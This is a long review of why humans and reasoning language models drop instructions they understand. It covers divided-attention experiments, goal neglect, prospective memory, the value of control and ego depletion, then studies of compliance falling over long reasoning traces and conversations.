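Practice can remove most of the interference between two tasks, even when both seem to need full attention. Spelke, Hirst and Neisser (1976), in *Skills of divided attention*, trained two people to read short stories silently while writing down dictated words. They practised for 29 one-hour sessions over six weeks and read three stories in each session. As soon as both had finished writing a word, the experimenter dictated the next.

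When Diane and John first took dictation while reading, their reading speed and comprehension fell sharply. Hirst, Spelke and colleagues (1980) recall in *Dividing attention without alternation or automaticity* that both returned to their levels without dictation after six weeks. But Diane and John didn't notice when the dictated words were related in meaning. They had learned to copy the words accurately without taking in much about them. The researchers then trained them to attend to the meaning as well, and had them write down a word's category instead of the word while they read.

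Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) offered a general explanation that distinguishes controlled processing, which takes effort, from automatic processing, which develops when people practise responding to the same things in the same way. Someone who always searches for the same few letters eventually spots them without a deliberate search. This doesn't happen if the letters to find keep swapping roles with the letters to ignore. But automatic responses can interrupt controlled processing and draw attention to things a person is trying to ignore.

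In *Limited capacity theories and the notion of automaticity*, a reply to critics, the dictation researchers explained that they had designed the later experiments to test whether people have a fixed central capacity at all. If practice can keep improving performance on two complex tasks, the supposed limit may only be a lack of skill.

Pashler disagrees, arguing that reading and writing may each need the bottleneck only now and then, so a practised person could fit one task into the pauses of the other. Measures taken over minutes, such as reading speed, would miss delays of a fraction of a second. He also questions whether well-practised actions are fully automatic, since skilled typists can stop themselves from typing a word when they hear a signal. The original study had two participants, so it is also hard to know how many other people could learn to do the same.

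Salvucci and Taatgen describe experiments by Schumacher and colleagues (2001) that tested the effect of practice with more precise timing. People pressed a finger to match the position of a circle and said "one", "two" or "three" to match the pitch of a tone. They practised the tasks separately on the first day, then both separately and together on the next four, giving the two tasks equal priority. Doing both at once slowed them down at first, but by the fifth day the delay had gone.

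The researchers then gave the same people the same tasks but told them to prioritize the tone. The circle appeared 50 to 500 milliseconds after the tone, and the delay came back. This suggests that part of the classic effect comes from being told to prioritize one task, because these people had already done both tasks without delay.

In a further experiment, the researchers reversed the match between circles and fingers, so that people responded to the leftmost circle with the rightmost finger. On the sixth day, some but not all people still showed interference. Harder choices evidently take longer to combine, even with practice.

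Researchers still disagree about whether practice removes the bottleneck or only shortens it. The delay could vanish because the mind can choose two responses at once, or because it chooses them one at a time but quickly enough to avoid a delay. Byrne and Anderson (2001), in *Serial Modules in Parallel*, argued that the second explanation is possible, using a computer model whose parts run in parallel but each do one thing at a time. In Salvucci and Taatgen's simulation, people see the circle faster than they identify the tone, so after practice the two 50-millisecond choices happen at different moments and neither delays the other.

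Salvucci and Taatgen also explain why beginners do badly. New tasks require people to keep retrieving the instructions from memory, which can handle only one retrieval at a time. Practice turns the instructions into ready-made responses and frees memory for other uses. In later experiments by Hazeltine and colleagues, trained people still showed a delay of about 10 milliseconds. This fits a short remaining bottleneck better than no bottleneck, though the delay is too short to matter for most practical purposes.

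### Tasks that use the same representations

Interference can also come from the content of the tasks. In an experiment by Navon and Miller, people searched one pair of words for a boy's name and another pair for a city. They responded more slowly to the names when the city pair contained a boy's name or a word related to one. The tasks required the same effort, but a word in the city search looked like a target for the name search.

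Pashler describes how a neural network could produce a bottleneck for a similar reason. Suppose the network represents each response as a different pattern of activity in the same set of units. The units can't settle into two patterns at once, so the network can choose only one response at a time, however many units it has.

The psychologists Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen have developed this idea into a general explanation of why people are bad at multitasking. A network that learns several related tasks can use the same internal representations for all of them. This speeds up learning, because what it learns on one task helps with the others. But if two tasks need the same representation to carry different contents at the same moment, they interfere. Separate representations would let the network do both at once, but it would have to learn each task from scratch. On this view, the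 limit on multitasking is a side effect of efficient learning, and practice helps because it gradually separates the tasks' representations.

Two tasks may overlap in ways that are not obvious. Someone who sees the word "green" in red ink might have to name the ink colour aloud and press a key to identify the word. The word also prompts them to say "green", which competes with "red", even though one task uses colour and speech and the other uses the written word and a finger.

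Hidden overlap is also the theory's weak point. Pashler notes that tasks with no apparent similarity, such as moving the eyes in response to a colour and pressing a button for a tone, delay each other by hundreds of milliseconds. Musslick and Cohen can reply that the two tasks share an internal representation that nobody has identified. To test that reply, researchers need to measure the overlap independently of the interference, which is hard to do in a human brain.

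### Signs of a shared capacity limit

If two tasks draw on the same limited capacity, making one harder should worsen performance on the other, whether a person or a machine is doing them. *Interpretations of Task Difficulty in terms of Resources*, another report by Navon and Gopher, describes this effect as the usual reason for believing that two tasks share a capacity. If following a rule and solving a problem share one, the rule should be followed less well as the problem gets harder.

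| Sign of a shared limit | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| People keep the rule less often on harder problems, even when the rule is just as easy to apply | Longer work, which gives more chances to slip |
| Stressing the rule lowers accuracy on hard problems but not on easy ones | A rule that rules out useful steps, which only hard problems need |
| An extra, unrelated task makes people break the rule more often | Poorer preparation, or hidden overlap between the tasks |
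| Practice on the problems alone makes people better at keeping the rule | Shorter work, which gives fewer chances to slip |
| Larger rewards for both the rule and the answer can't bring both back to their full level | A direct conflict between the rule and the answer |

No single sign is enough to show that two tasks draw on the same limited resource. Navon himself later argued, in *Resources* (subtitled "a theoretical soup stone?"), that many effects psychologists attribute to limited resources are equally likely without them. The subtitle refers to a folk tale in which a stone gets the credit for a soup flavoured by its other ingredients. Navon's criticism covers three tests that rely on how task difficulty interacts with the available resources, which researchers had considered more diagnostic than others.

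A harder task does not always take more effort. Martin-Emerson and Wickens had people keep a moving cursor on a target and press a key whenever an arrow appeared. When the cursor moved less predictably, people tracked it worse but responded to the arrow just as fast. If both tasks drew on a single supply of effort, responses should have slowed, unless people put no extra effort into the harder tracking. A lack of interference is therefore evidence against a shared supply only if the harder version of the task takes more from it.

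Changing the rewards is a more direct test, provided the rule doesn't block any step the problem needs. In the worked example, the person can answer 80% of hard problems correctly or follow the rule every time, but can't do both. If a larger reward for following the rule raised compliance from 0% to 100% and accuracy fell to 56%, the result would fit a shared limit. If accuracy stayed at 80%, the person either already had effort to spare or found more when the reward rose. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by raising the reward for the answer alone. A person who can find more effort should then solve more problems, whereas one who was already putting as much effort as possible into the answer should stay at 80%.

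## Why people drop rules they understand

In 1996, the psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues described a task that produces goal neglect, in which people ignore an instruction they can repeat. According to *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*, they first designed the task for patients with frontal lobe damage but found that some healthy people failed in the same way.

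In this letter-monitoring task, pairs of characters flash side by side in quick succession. The person watches one side, reads out any letters there and ignores digits. Late in each trial, a plus or minus sign appears. A plus means to watch the right side from then on, and a minus means to watch the left. People who show goal neglect ignore the sign and keep reading from the side they started on. *Binet's Error* mentions stringent tests that make sure people understand and remember the instructions before they start.

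When people drop a rule they understand, the failure looks a little like the trace in which GPT-OSS-120B solved a geometry problem in English and then wrote that it should have reasoned in Spanish. In both cases, the instruction was available but wasn't followed during the work.

Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, measured how often people drop rules they understand. They gave 88 adults two tasks with five rules each, and nobody could begin until they had correctly said what to do in every situation. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a person got fewer than a quarter of its trials right. Counting each person's performance on each rule as one case, they found neglect in 28% of cases. In 65% of those, the person still described the rule correctly at the end. People therefore neglected a rule they remembered in about 18%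 of all cases, and forgetting may explain many of the other cases of neglect.

Some of these failures may have come from slowness, because each display lasted only two seconds and late responses did not count. Still, rule-following scores correlated at 0.57 with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Four ordinary tests of short-term memory correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.35 to 0.45. The 0.57 correlation did not change when the researchers excluded every rule that a person had misdescribed, so forgetting the rules does not explain the link.

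### More rules, more neglect

People do not necessarily neglect rules more at harder moments in a task. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes a 2008 experiment by Duncan's group that separated the demands of the moment from the length of the instructions. People saw two digits, each inside a coloured shape. If the shapes matched in colour or form but not both, they pressed a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise, they did nothing.

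Half of the people also learned a second task, adding the digits whenever no shapes surrounded them. The experimenters then told them that no such displays would appear in the main part of the experiment, and none did. Both groups did the same work, but those who had learned the extra task were much more likely to neglect a rule. A common error was to press a key when the shapes matched in both colour and form, as if two matches were the same as one.

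*Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* reports a similar result. People were given either two or four new rules, and a cue told them which one to apply at each moment. They missed more targets with four rules, even though the task at any given moment was no more complicated.

Duncan's group explained these findings with a "task model", a mental plan of everything the task requires that people build as they take in instructions. The plan has limited capacity, so its parts compete, and a weakly represented rule may drop out even though the person can still recite it.

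Bhandari and Duncan later revised this explanation. They gave 32 people tasks with two separate parts, such as one about vehicles and one about books, and only one part applied on each trial. In the vehicles part, people usually touched a box containing a lower-case letter. On a quarter of trials, a dot appeared under that box, and they had to touch the dot instead. People neglected the dot rule more often when the same part of the task had extra rules for choosing a picture, but extra rules in the other part made no difference. Neglect therefore depends less on the total number of rules than on how many a person has to tell apart when using them.

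They also found that neglect developed during the first few trials, when people were first turning the instructions into behaviour. This suggests that people had taken in the rule but failed to put it to use. A brain-imaging experiment, *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials*, supports the same explanation. More complex instructions did not weaken the pattern of brain activity that identified a rule, although the scan may have been too coarse to detect a change.

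Duncan's former student Biondo (2017) found that the demands of the moment sometimes do matter, in *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure*. Her results were mixed, and complexity seemed to increase neglect only when it was closely tied to the event that should have triggered the rule.

Goal neglect therefore offers limited support for the idea that hard problems use up the capacity needed for rules. A difficult equation may be short and come with no extra instructions, and the original task-model theory gives no reason to expect more neglect on it. The revised version gives some reason, because the steps of the solution and the rule about how to write them belong to the same part of the task. Researchers could test a reasoning model as in the digit experiment, by adding an instruction to the prompt that never applies. If the model then broke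 a rule against commas more often on an easy sum, the size of the instructions would be affecting compliance, since the difficulty hadn't changed.

### Remembering to act later

To follow a deferred rule, such as ending with a set phrase, a person also has to remember it at the right moment. Psychologists call this prospective memory. In the standard experiment, people do an ongoing task, such as deciding whether strings of letters are real words. They also have to press a special key if they see a certain word, such as "rake". Nobody reminds them when it appears.

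Rebekah Smith (2003), in *The Cost of Remembering to Remember in Event-Based Prospective Memory*, found that people who intended to act when a special word appeared took longer to judge the other words. Those who slowed down more also remembered the intention better. In her theory, people have to keep some attention ready for the special word, which leaves less for the ongoing task. If so, a harder ongoing task will leave less attention for the intention. But careful people may be both slower and better at remembering, so the correlation alone does not establish that attention moved from one task to the other.

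Mark McDaniel and Gilles Einstein argue that people don't always need to watch for the cue. In their multiprocess theory, an intention can also come to mind by itself if the ongoing task makes a person process the cue in the right way. McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues call such a cue focal in *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (2015). If the task is to recognize words, the word "rake" is a focal cue because people have to process the whole word anyway. The cue "any word beginning with r" isn't focal, because the task doesn't draw attention to first letters.

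One experiment they describe tests this theory against Smith's. The researchers stressed the importance of the ongoing task and showed the special cue only once, after more than 500 trials, when people had largely stopped watching for it. Most still responded to a focal cue, but very few responded to a non-focal one. If every intention depended on prepared attention, people should have missed the focal cue too.

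In another experiment, people learned an intention and were told to suspend it for a while. The experimenters stopped them at various points and asked what they were thinking about. Before the special word appeared, none of the 82 participants mentioned the intention. Just after the word first appeared, about 40% did, because the word alone had brought the intention back to mind.

### Slowing down by choice

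Smith and McDaniel agree that when people do watch for a cue, they slow down because watching takes capacity. Heathcote, Loft and Remington (2015), in *Slow down and remember to remember!*, proposed instead that people slow down deliberately, because if they answer the ongoing task too quickly, they may respond before they notice the cue.

Their argument rests on a model of how people make quick decisions. Each possible response gathers evidence at its own rate, and the first to reach its threshold wins. In one version of the model, the response time is:

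response time = t₀ + (b − a) / v

Here b is the threshold, a is the amount of evidence at the start, v is the rate at which evidence builds up, and t₀ is the time needed to see the stimulus and move a finger. If a person needs 80 more units of evidence to respond and gathers 100 per second, the response takes 1 second, including 0.2 seconds for seeing and moving. The person could slow to 1.2 seconds by requiring 100 more units instead of 80, which is a decision to be more cautious, or by gathering only 80 per second, which suggests that some capacity is being used for something else.

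Accuracy and the spread of response times can distinguish these explanations, but average response times can't. A higher threshold usually makes people more accurate, because a wrong response with a head start is less likely to win. If evidence for the correct response builds up more slowly, people make more errors. When Heathcote and colleagues fitted models to earlier data and two new data sets, thresholds rose consistently and the rate at which evidence built up hardly changed. In one data set, people delayed mainly when the item in front of them might have contained the cue.

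Another test is to make people wait before responding. If they miss non-focal cues only because they respond too soon, a short delay should help. Ball, Vogel and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary Conditions on Delayed Responding Theories of PM*, cite research in which a 600-millisecond delay removed the usual advantage of focal cues. They ran five experiments on how far that result generalizes, and they doubt that delay alone can explain how people detect cues.

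### When the main task gets harder

The theories are most relevant to the erosion of rules when the ongoing task becomes harder, and the evidence on this is mixed. Meier and Zimmermann (2015), in *Loads and loads and loads*, review experiments in which people remembered intentions less well when they held three words in mind instead of two. Doing arithmetic or generating random numbers also impaired remembering, but repeating a sound aloud did not. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* describes experiments in which generating random numbers disrupted spontaneous remembering but a moderately demanding task did not.

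Meier and Zimmermann also distinguished failing to notice a cue from forgetting what to do about it. People in their experiments held down one key and had to release it to press a special one, so releasing the key suggested that they had noticed the cue. A harder ongoing task mainly affected whether they then pressed the right key, so people remembered that they had to do something but not always what it was.

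The most detailed recent test is *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2026). Its co-authors include Heathcote and Loft, who had earlier argued against shared capacity. In the study, 48 students judged whether two aircraft would pass within five nautical miles of each other. On a fifth of the trials, the aircraft met a special rule, and the student had to press "redirect" instead. The easy rule was to look for a speed ending in 0 or 5. The hard rule was to subtract one speed from the other and look for a difference ending in 7.

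The researchers separately varied the difficulty of the judgement by changing how close the distance between the aircraft was to five miles. Each student completed 1,600 trials.

| | Easy judgement | Hard judgement | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement correct | 86.8% | 71.8% | 80.1% | 78.6% |
| Special rule followed | 75.7% | 76.0% | 84.2% | 67.6% |

Harder judgements lowered students' accuracy by 15 points but did not affect how often they followed the rule. The decision model fitted the data best if evidence for "redirect" built up more slowly when the judgements were hard, which is what a shared limit would produce. The students seem to have compensated by requiring less evidence before they pressed the key, so the unchanged rate of rule-following does not rule out a shared limit.

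Boag and colleagues conclude that people share capacity between demanding tasks, although earlier experiments with easy tasks gave little sign of it. Their evidence depends on quantities that nobody can observe directly, and they compared only variants of one model. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to infer capacity directly from a compliance rate, because people with less capacity for a rule can still protect it by changing their priorities.

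The students also had reasons to keep responding to the cues, since the experimenters told them that both tasks were equally important and missed cues reduced their pay. Most of the studies covered in *How important is importance for prospective memory?* found that people remember an intention better when it matters more, sometimes at the expense of the ongoing task.

### Thinking aloud under load

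The experiments so far use rules about what to do. The closest human parallel to a rule about how to reason is the instruction to think aloud. Psychologists use it to find out how people solve problems, and participants are supposed to follow it the whole time they work.

In their 1980 article *Verbal Reports as Data*, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon observed that people under a heavy mental load tend to stop talking or report less of what they are thinking. Experimenters therefore usually remind a silent participant to keep talking. The participant still understands the instruction, and a short prompt is often enough to restart the commentary.

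Ericsson and Simon attributed the silence to the effort of putting thoughts into words. A thought that is already in words takes little extra work to say, but an image or a movement has to be translated first, which takes time and attention. Explaining why one is doing something is harder still, because it requires thoughts that solving the problem does not. People should therefore find it easier to keep talking while solving a word puzzle than while solving a problem about rotating shapes.

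In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 comparisons of people working aloud and in silence. They found that simply thinking aloud made almost no difference to accuracy, although it often took longer. When experimenters also asked for explanations, people tended to do better. This suggests that falling silent doesn't usually improve the answer, at least on the kinds of problem in those studies. People may do it to save time or effort.

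People may also sometimes fall silent because they have nothing to report, either because a solution came to them through recognition or because they are stuck. Ericsson and Simon's observation doesn't measure how silence increases with each step in difficulty, so it can't be compared with the figures for reasoning models.

The comparison with people is limited because a person who drops the rule and stops speaking can go on reasoning as before, while a reasoning model that stops writing its trace loses the intermediate steps it was using. The model can still drop a requirement about the form of the trace, such as its language or punctuation, without losing those steps.

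### The value and cost of control

If people could keep a rule but don't, they may have judged that it isn't worth the effort. Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen set out this idea formally in *The Expected Value of Control* (2013). They propose that the brain chooses what to control, and how strongly, by comparing the likely benefits with the cost:

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ P(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

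The signal is a particular effort of control, such as "check each word before saying it". The state is the situation, including the difficulty of the problem. The sum adds up the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Value includes both immediate and later rewards. More intense control takes more effort, which lowers the total, and people choose the signal with the highest total.

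In the previous section's example, a person had to give up some accuracy on a hard problem to avoid saying "so". Under the formula, a person might drop the rule even when keeping it would not make the answer worse. Suppose keeping the rule is worth 3 points, and checking each word raises the chance of keeping it from 20% to 90%. The expected benefit of checking is 0.7 × 3, or 2.1 points. If checking takes effort equivalent to 1 point on an easy problem, it is worthwhile.

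On a hard problem, the same checking takes more concentration, and that effort might subtract 3 points. Checking now loses 0.9 points overall, so the person stops. As in the earlier example, a larger reward for following the rule, such as 5 points, would make checking worthwhile again.

The formula is easy to fit to almost any behaviour after the event because researchers can't see the values and costs directly, so they need a separate way to measure them. In a 2013 experiment, Westbrook, Kester and Braver had people choose between a demanding memory task and an easier one that paid less. People gave up more money to avoid the demanding task as it became harder, and the amount they gave up measures how much they wanted to avoid the effort.

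The value side of the formula corresponds closely to the priority account of reasoning models. The effort side is harder to apply to them, because a language model does roughly the same amount of computation to write a comma as a full stop. Avoiding commas therefore does not obviously require effort in the human sense.

### What operators give up first

In the 1970s, Jean-Claude Sperandio studied how French air traffic controllers coped with busy periods. When there were few aircraft, they considered many details about each one and gave it an individual route. As traffic increased, they considered fewer details and relied more on standard routes. They changed their method so that they could still keep the aircraft apart, which was their main purpose.

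Raby and Wickens found a similar pattern in 1994, when pilots flew simulated landings at three levels of workload. As the workload increased, the pilots cut back on less important tasks before more important ones, which psychologists call task shedding. This is useful when the dropped task is nonessential, but a rule about how to work can look nonessential to the person doing the work.

Overloaded people do not always drop the least important task first. Wickens and colleagues modelled how they choose their next task, based on its priority and on how interesting, easy and noticeable it is. They also assumed that people are reluctant to leave a task they have begun. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light near Miami and did not notice in time that the aircraft was descending. They are very unlikely to have thought the light mattered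 more than their altitude. So when someone drops a rule, that is only weak evidence that they gave it a low priority.

### Does willpower run out?

A popular explanation for such failures is that self-control runs down with use, like fuel. Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed this in 1998, after an experiment in which people who resisted chocolates and ate radishes instead gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle than people who were allowed the chocolates. The researchers called the effect ego depletion, and many small studies seemed to confirm it.

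Large replications have mostly not found that using self-control on one task makes people do worse on the next. In 2016, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues reported a test by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. After a task meant to use up self-control, people did worse on the next one by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. In 2021, Vohs and colleagues found a difference of 0.06 across 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Dang and colleagues did find an effect that year, in 12 laboratories, but it was only about 0.1.

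Any real effect of these short tasks is probably too small to explain why people abandon a rule. The replications don't rule out an effect of fatigue after hours of work. People can also fail more often late in a task without having depleted a mental resource. In Biondo's experiments, people made more errors overall, and more late in the task, when they had practised for a long time and the event that called for the rule was rare.

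## Why longer reasoning breaks more rules

Reasoning models, like people, may fail more often late in a task even when they haven't run out of any resource. Hard problems produce long reasoning traces, which give a model more chances to break a rule and put more text between the instruction and the words it is currently writing.

### More steps, more chances

Suppose a model must reason without commas, and at each word it has the same small probability h of writing one. The chance that it gets past the first word without a comma is 1 − h. If the risk at each word doesn't depend on what happened before, the chance that it gets past two words is (1 − h) × (1 − h), and after n words:

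chance of keeping the rule = (1 − h)ⁿ

With a risk of one in a thousand per word, the formula gives these results:

| Words in the trace | Chance of keeping the rule |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |
| 8,000 | 0.03% |

The model's effort and aims are the same in every row. For it to keep the rule 61% of the time at 8,000 words, the risk of breaking the rule at each word would have to be sixteen times smaller, or about one in 16,000.

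In practice, the risk varies from word to word, since a comma is more likely after "First" than between "the" and "sum". This variation matters little if long and short traces have a similar average risk per word. Differences between whole traces matter more. Suppose half of the traces carry no risk and the other half carry a risk of two in a thousand per word. The average is still one in a thousand, but half of the traces comply even at 8,000 words. So if compliance levels off as traces get longer, what happens early in a trace may determine whether the model follows the rule.

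The formula fits prohibitions best. A deferred rule applies only once, so a longer trace gives the model no extra chances to break it. The formula also covers only the text that a test checks, which for MathIF is normally the answer. If longer traces lower MathIF scores, most of the effect must come from something other than extra chances to break rules in the trace.

Longer chains don't always produce more failures. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open models on simple deductions over random symbols, with chains of up to 128 steps. The instruction-tuned models, which answer briefly, still got every chain right at 128 steps. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 85% right, which implies a risk of about 0.13% per step if the risk is constant. These are errors of deduction rather than broken style rules, but they illustrate that length does little harm when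 the risk at each step is close to zero.

### How an instruction loses its share of attention

To write the next token, a language model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. It gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a model spread its attention evenly, an instruction of P tokens would receive this share after t further tokens:

share = P / (P + t)

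A 20-token instruction would receive 3.8% of the attention after 500 tokens and 0.25% after 8,000. The model can still read the instruction, but its attention is spread over far more text.

Trained models don't spread their attention evenly, so the real loss could be smaller or larger. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured how much of a prompt remains inside the network as the text grows. Xiang took pairs of prompts, some differing in only one word, and followed both prompts in each pair with the same human-written passage. At each point in the passage, Xiang compared the network's internal states under the two prompts. Since the passage was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts.

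The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the length of the text and a larger α means faster forgetting. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At α = 0.6, making the text ten times longer cuts the difference to a quarter. The difference shrank at about the same rate for pairs of unrelated sentences as for pairs that differed in one word.

Xiang also proved that, in a broad class of networks, the prompt's direct influence on the next token eventually vanishes if the text after the prompt stays the same. However, the proof gives no useful limit for trained models at the lengths tested, which were up to about 2,000 tokens.

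Xiang tested whether the falling share of attention causes the forgetting by raising the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grew with the length of the text. This correction would exactly cancel the loss in a model that spread its attention evenly. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, it lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25 in the last layer measured. Tuning the correction separately for each attention head, one of the parallel units that compute attention, almost completely stopped the decay in that layer. In earlier layers, the prompt's influence grew with distance.

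The uniform correction raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, by 16%, and the tuned one raised it by at least 140%. A half-strength version raised it by only 2.6% but still left α at 0.48. When Xiang instead boosted an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt, the forgetting slowed much less, so general disruption of the model can't explain the whole effect.

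More attention to an instruction can also improve compliance. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The half-strength correction raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. A larger version of the model improved from 84% to between 94% and 100%, but a constant boost worked just as well as one that grew with the text. Extra attention therefore helped, but the test doesn't prove that the instruction's shrinking share of attention had caused the failures. The larger model also started writing about the instruction in the second half of many outputs.

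Models keep following some instructions because their own text reinforces them. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text after 512 tokens with more than 80% accuracy, but it could no longer detect a changed detail or a paraphrase. If a model has been writing in French, that text is evidence that the next word should also be French. This may help explain why the models in ReasonIF followed the language rule more often than the rules on commas or capital letters. A text without commas is a much weaker reminder of the rule, and once the model uses a comma, the text becomes evidence for using more.

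### Attention while writing the answer

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, looked for the same loss of attention in models that reason before answering. They prompted models to respond to instructions either directly or after thinking step by step. One of their two tests was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Thinking first lowered compliance in 13 of 14 models on this test. Llama-3-8B's compliance fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

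The researchers then had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that stated a rule. They measured the average attention those words received while a model wrote its answer, and calculated the drop caused by thinking:

attention drop = attention when answering directly − attention after thinking

There was a drop in most cases. In the small models studied, the average drop was larger when thinking worsened compliance than when thinking improved it.

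Some drop is expected, because any text between the rule and the answer takes a share of the attention. The difference between the good and bad cases is more informative, but it is only a correlation. Xiang also found that attention weights are a poor guide to what a trained model uses, since some tokens receive a lot of attention but carry little information about the prompt.

Li and colleagues also measured, for each model, the correlation between the length of its thinking and how much thinking changed its compliance. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.15, and most were close to zero. This counts against distance as the main reason that thinking hurt compliance, because longer thinking should then have done more harm. However, many of the prompts were short writing tasks, so the thinking may have been too brief for distance to matter much.

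### Lengthening and shortening the trace

Fu and colleagues used MathIF to run several experiments on length. In the simplest, they sorted the outputs of three models into six groups by trace length. Both the strict and lenient scores fell as the traces got longer. This comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty.

In another experiment, the researchers made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reason for longer about the same primary-school problems by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to end its trace. The lenient score fell steadily as they increased the number of additions from two to eight.

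This experiment is better evidence that length itself has an effect, because the problems stayed equally hard. It also supports distance as the explanation over extra chances to slip, since the rules applied to the answer. But the experiment used only one small model, and adding "Wait" both lengthens the trace and signals that something may be wrong with a solution the model was ready to give. That signal could shift the model's attention from the rule back to the mathematics.

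The researchers also changed trace length through training. They trained the same model further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and gave no reward to any response above a maximum length.

| Maximum response length in training | Strict score | Lenient score | Accuracy on harder mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14% | 36.62% | 36.13% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 39.88% | 28.73% |
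| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.75% | 36.32% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 35.87% | 40.03% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 34.13% | 39.82% |

The model trained with the lowest maximum length followed the most rules and was the worst at mathematics, but the effect is small. The highest and lowest strict scores differ by only 20 of MathIF's 420 problems. Each setting also appears to have had only one training run, so chance could explain some of the differences. Training with a low maximum also teaches a model to finish quickly, which may change more than the distance between the rule and the answer.

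If distance is the problem, repeating the rule near the answer should help. Fu and colleagues extended the trace with "Wait" and then repeated the rule just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's strict score rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while the share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. Across the 420 problems, 65 more responses followed every rule and 26 fewer answers were correct.

The other two models lost more accuracy, and their scores improved less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's strict score rose from 17.14% to 21.66%, but its accuracy fell from 31.67% to 22.38%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's lenient score rose by less than one point, while its accuracy fell from 51.90% to 30.00%.

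Repeating the rule at the end brings it closer, but it might also increase compliance by making the rule seem more important. The fall in correct answers suggests that the reminder also disrupted the mathematics, or led models to favour the rule when it conflicted with the solution. Researchers could test for the effect of emphasis by stating the rule twice at the start of the prompt. If that raised compliance as much as a reminder at the end, distance would explain little of the gain.

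A reminder at the end also comes too late for most rules about the reasoning trace. It can still prompt the model to add a closing phrase, but by then any banned commas are already written. To help the model follow a prohibition, the reminder would have to appear at intervals during the reasoning.

### Prohibitions in long conversations

Long conversations also put more text between a rule and the response. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had models investigate a simulated software fault. At the second turn, the models read a file containing eight rules, five prohibitions and three requirements. After 5 to 25 turns, Gamage asked for a detailed report on the fault and checked it against all eight rules.

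Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest decline in compliance. The table gives its results for 30 trials at each depth, with no added material in the prompt.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No use of "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
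| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with a set marker | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The study's title is broader than these results. Mistral's compliance with the bans on bullet points and code blocks fell sharply, but it mostly followed the other three prohibitions. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point ban also fell, from 60% to 10%, but it included the required closing marker in fewer than half of its reports at every depth. Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules in every trial of this version, so a long conversation doesn't always weaken prohibitions.

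The request for a report was the same at every depth, so the number of chances to use a bullet point probably changed little. The constant-risk formula therefore can't easily explain the decline. Gamage attributes the decline mainly to the instruction's falling share of attention. Across the study, failures rose with the number of tokens in the conversation, and the number of turns made almost no difference after controlling for tokens.

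Gamage also considers another explanation, which the experiment can't rule out. Each response that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy in the next one, whereas a response without bullet points leaves no visible pattern to copy. The same process could weaken a prohibition, because a model that uses bullet points once can copy its own mistake. Longer outputs would then break more rules more because bad examples build up than because the instruction is farther away.

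Requirements can last longer than prohibitions in a long conversation, where the model adds an example to the context each time it follows one. Mittal found the reverse when he added other tasks to a single prompt. A single reasoning trace may require a closing phrase only once, so the model has no earlier example to follow.

### Rules that thinking helps

If every extra step of reasoning made a model worse at following rules, turning its reasoning off should help it follow all of them. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested this on IFEval with five sizes of Qwen3, a family of models whose thinking users can switch on or off. Each model had the same prompts and weights in both settings, and only the final answer was scored.

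Thinking lowered the share of prompts with every rule satisfied by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Thinking raised compliance by 5.3 points for rules that need planning, such as writing a set number of words or using a letter a set number of times. It lowered compliance by 8.5 points for rules that need exact form, such as avoiding commas, writing only in capitals or ending with a given phrase.

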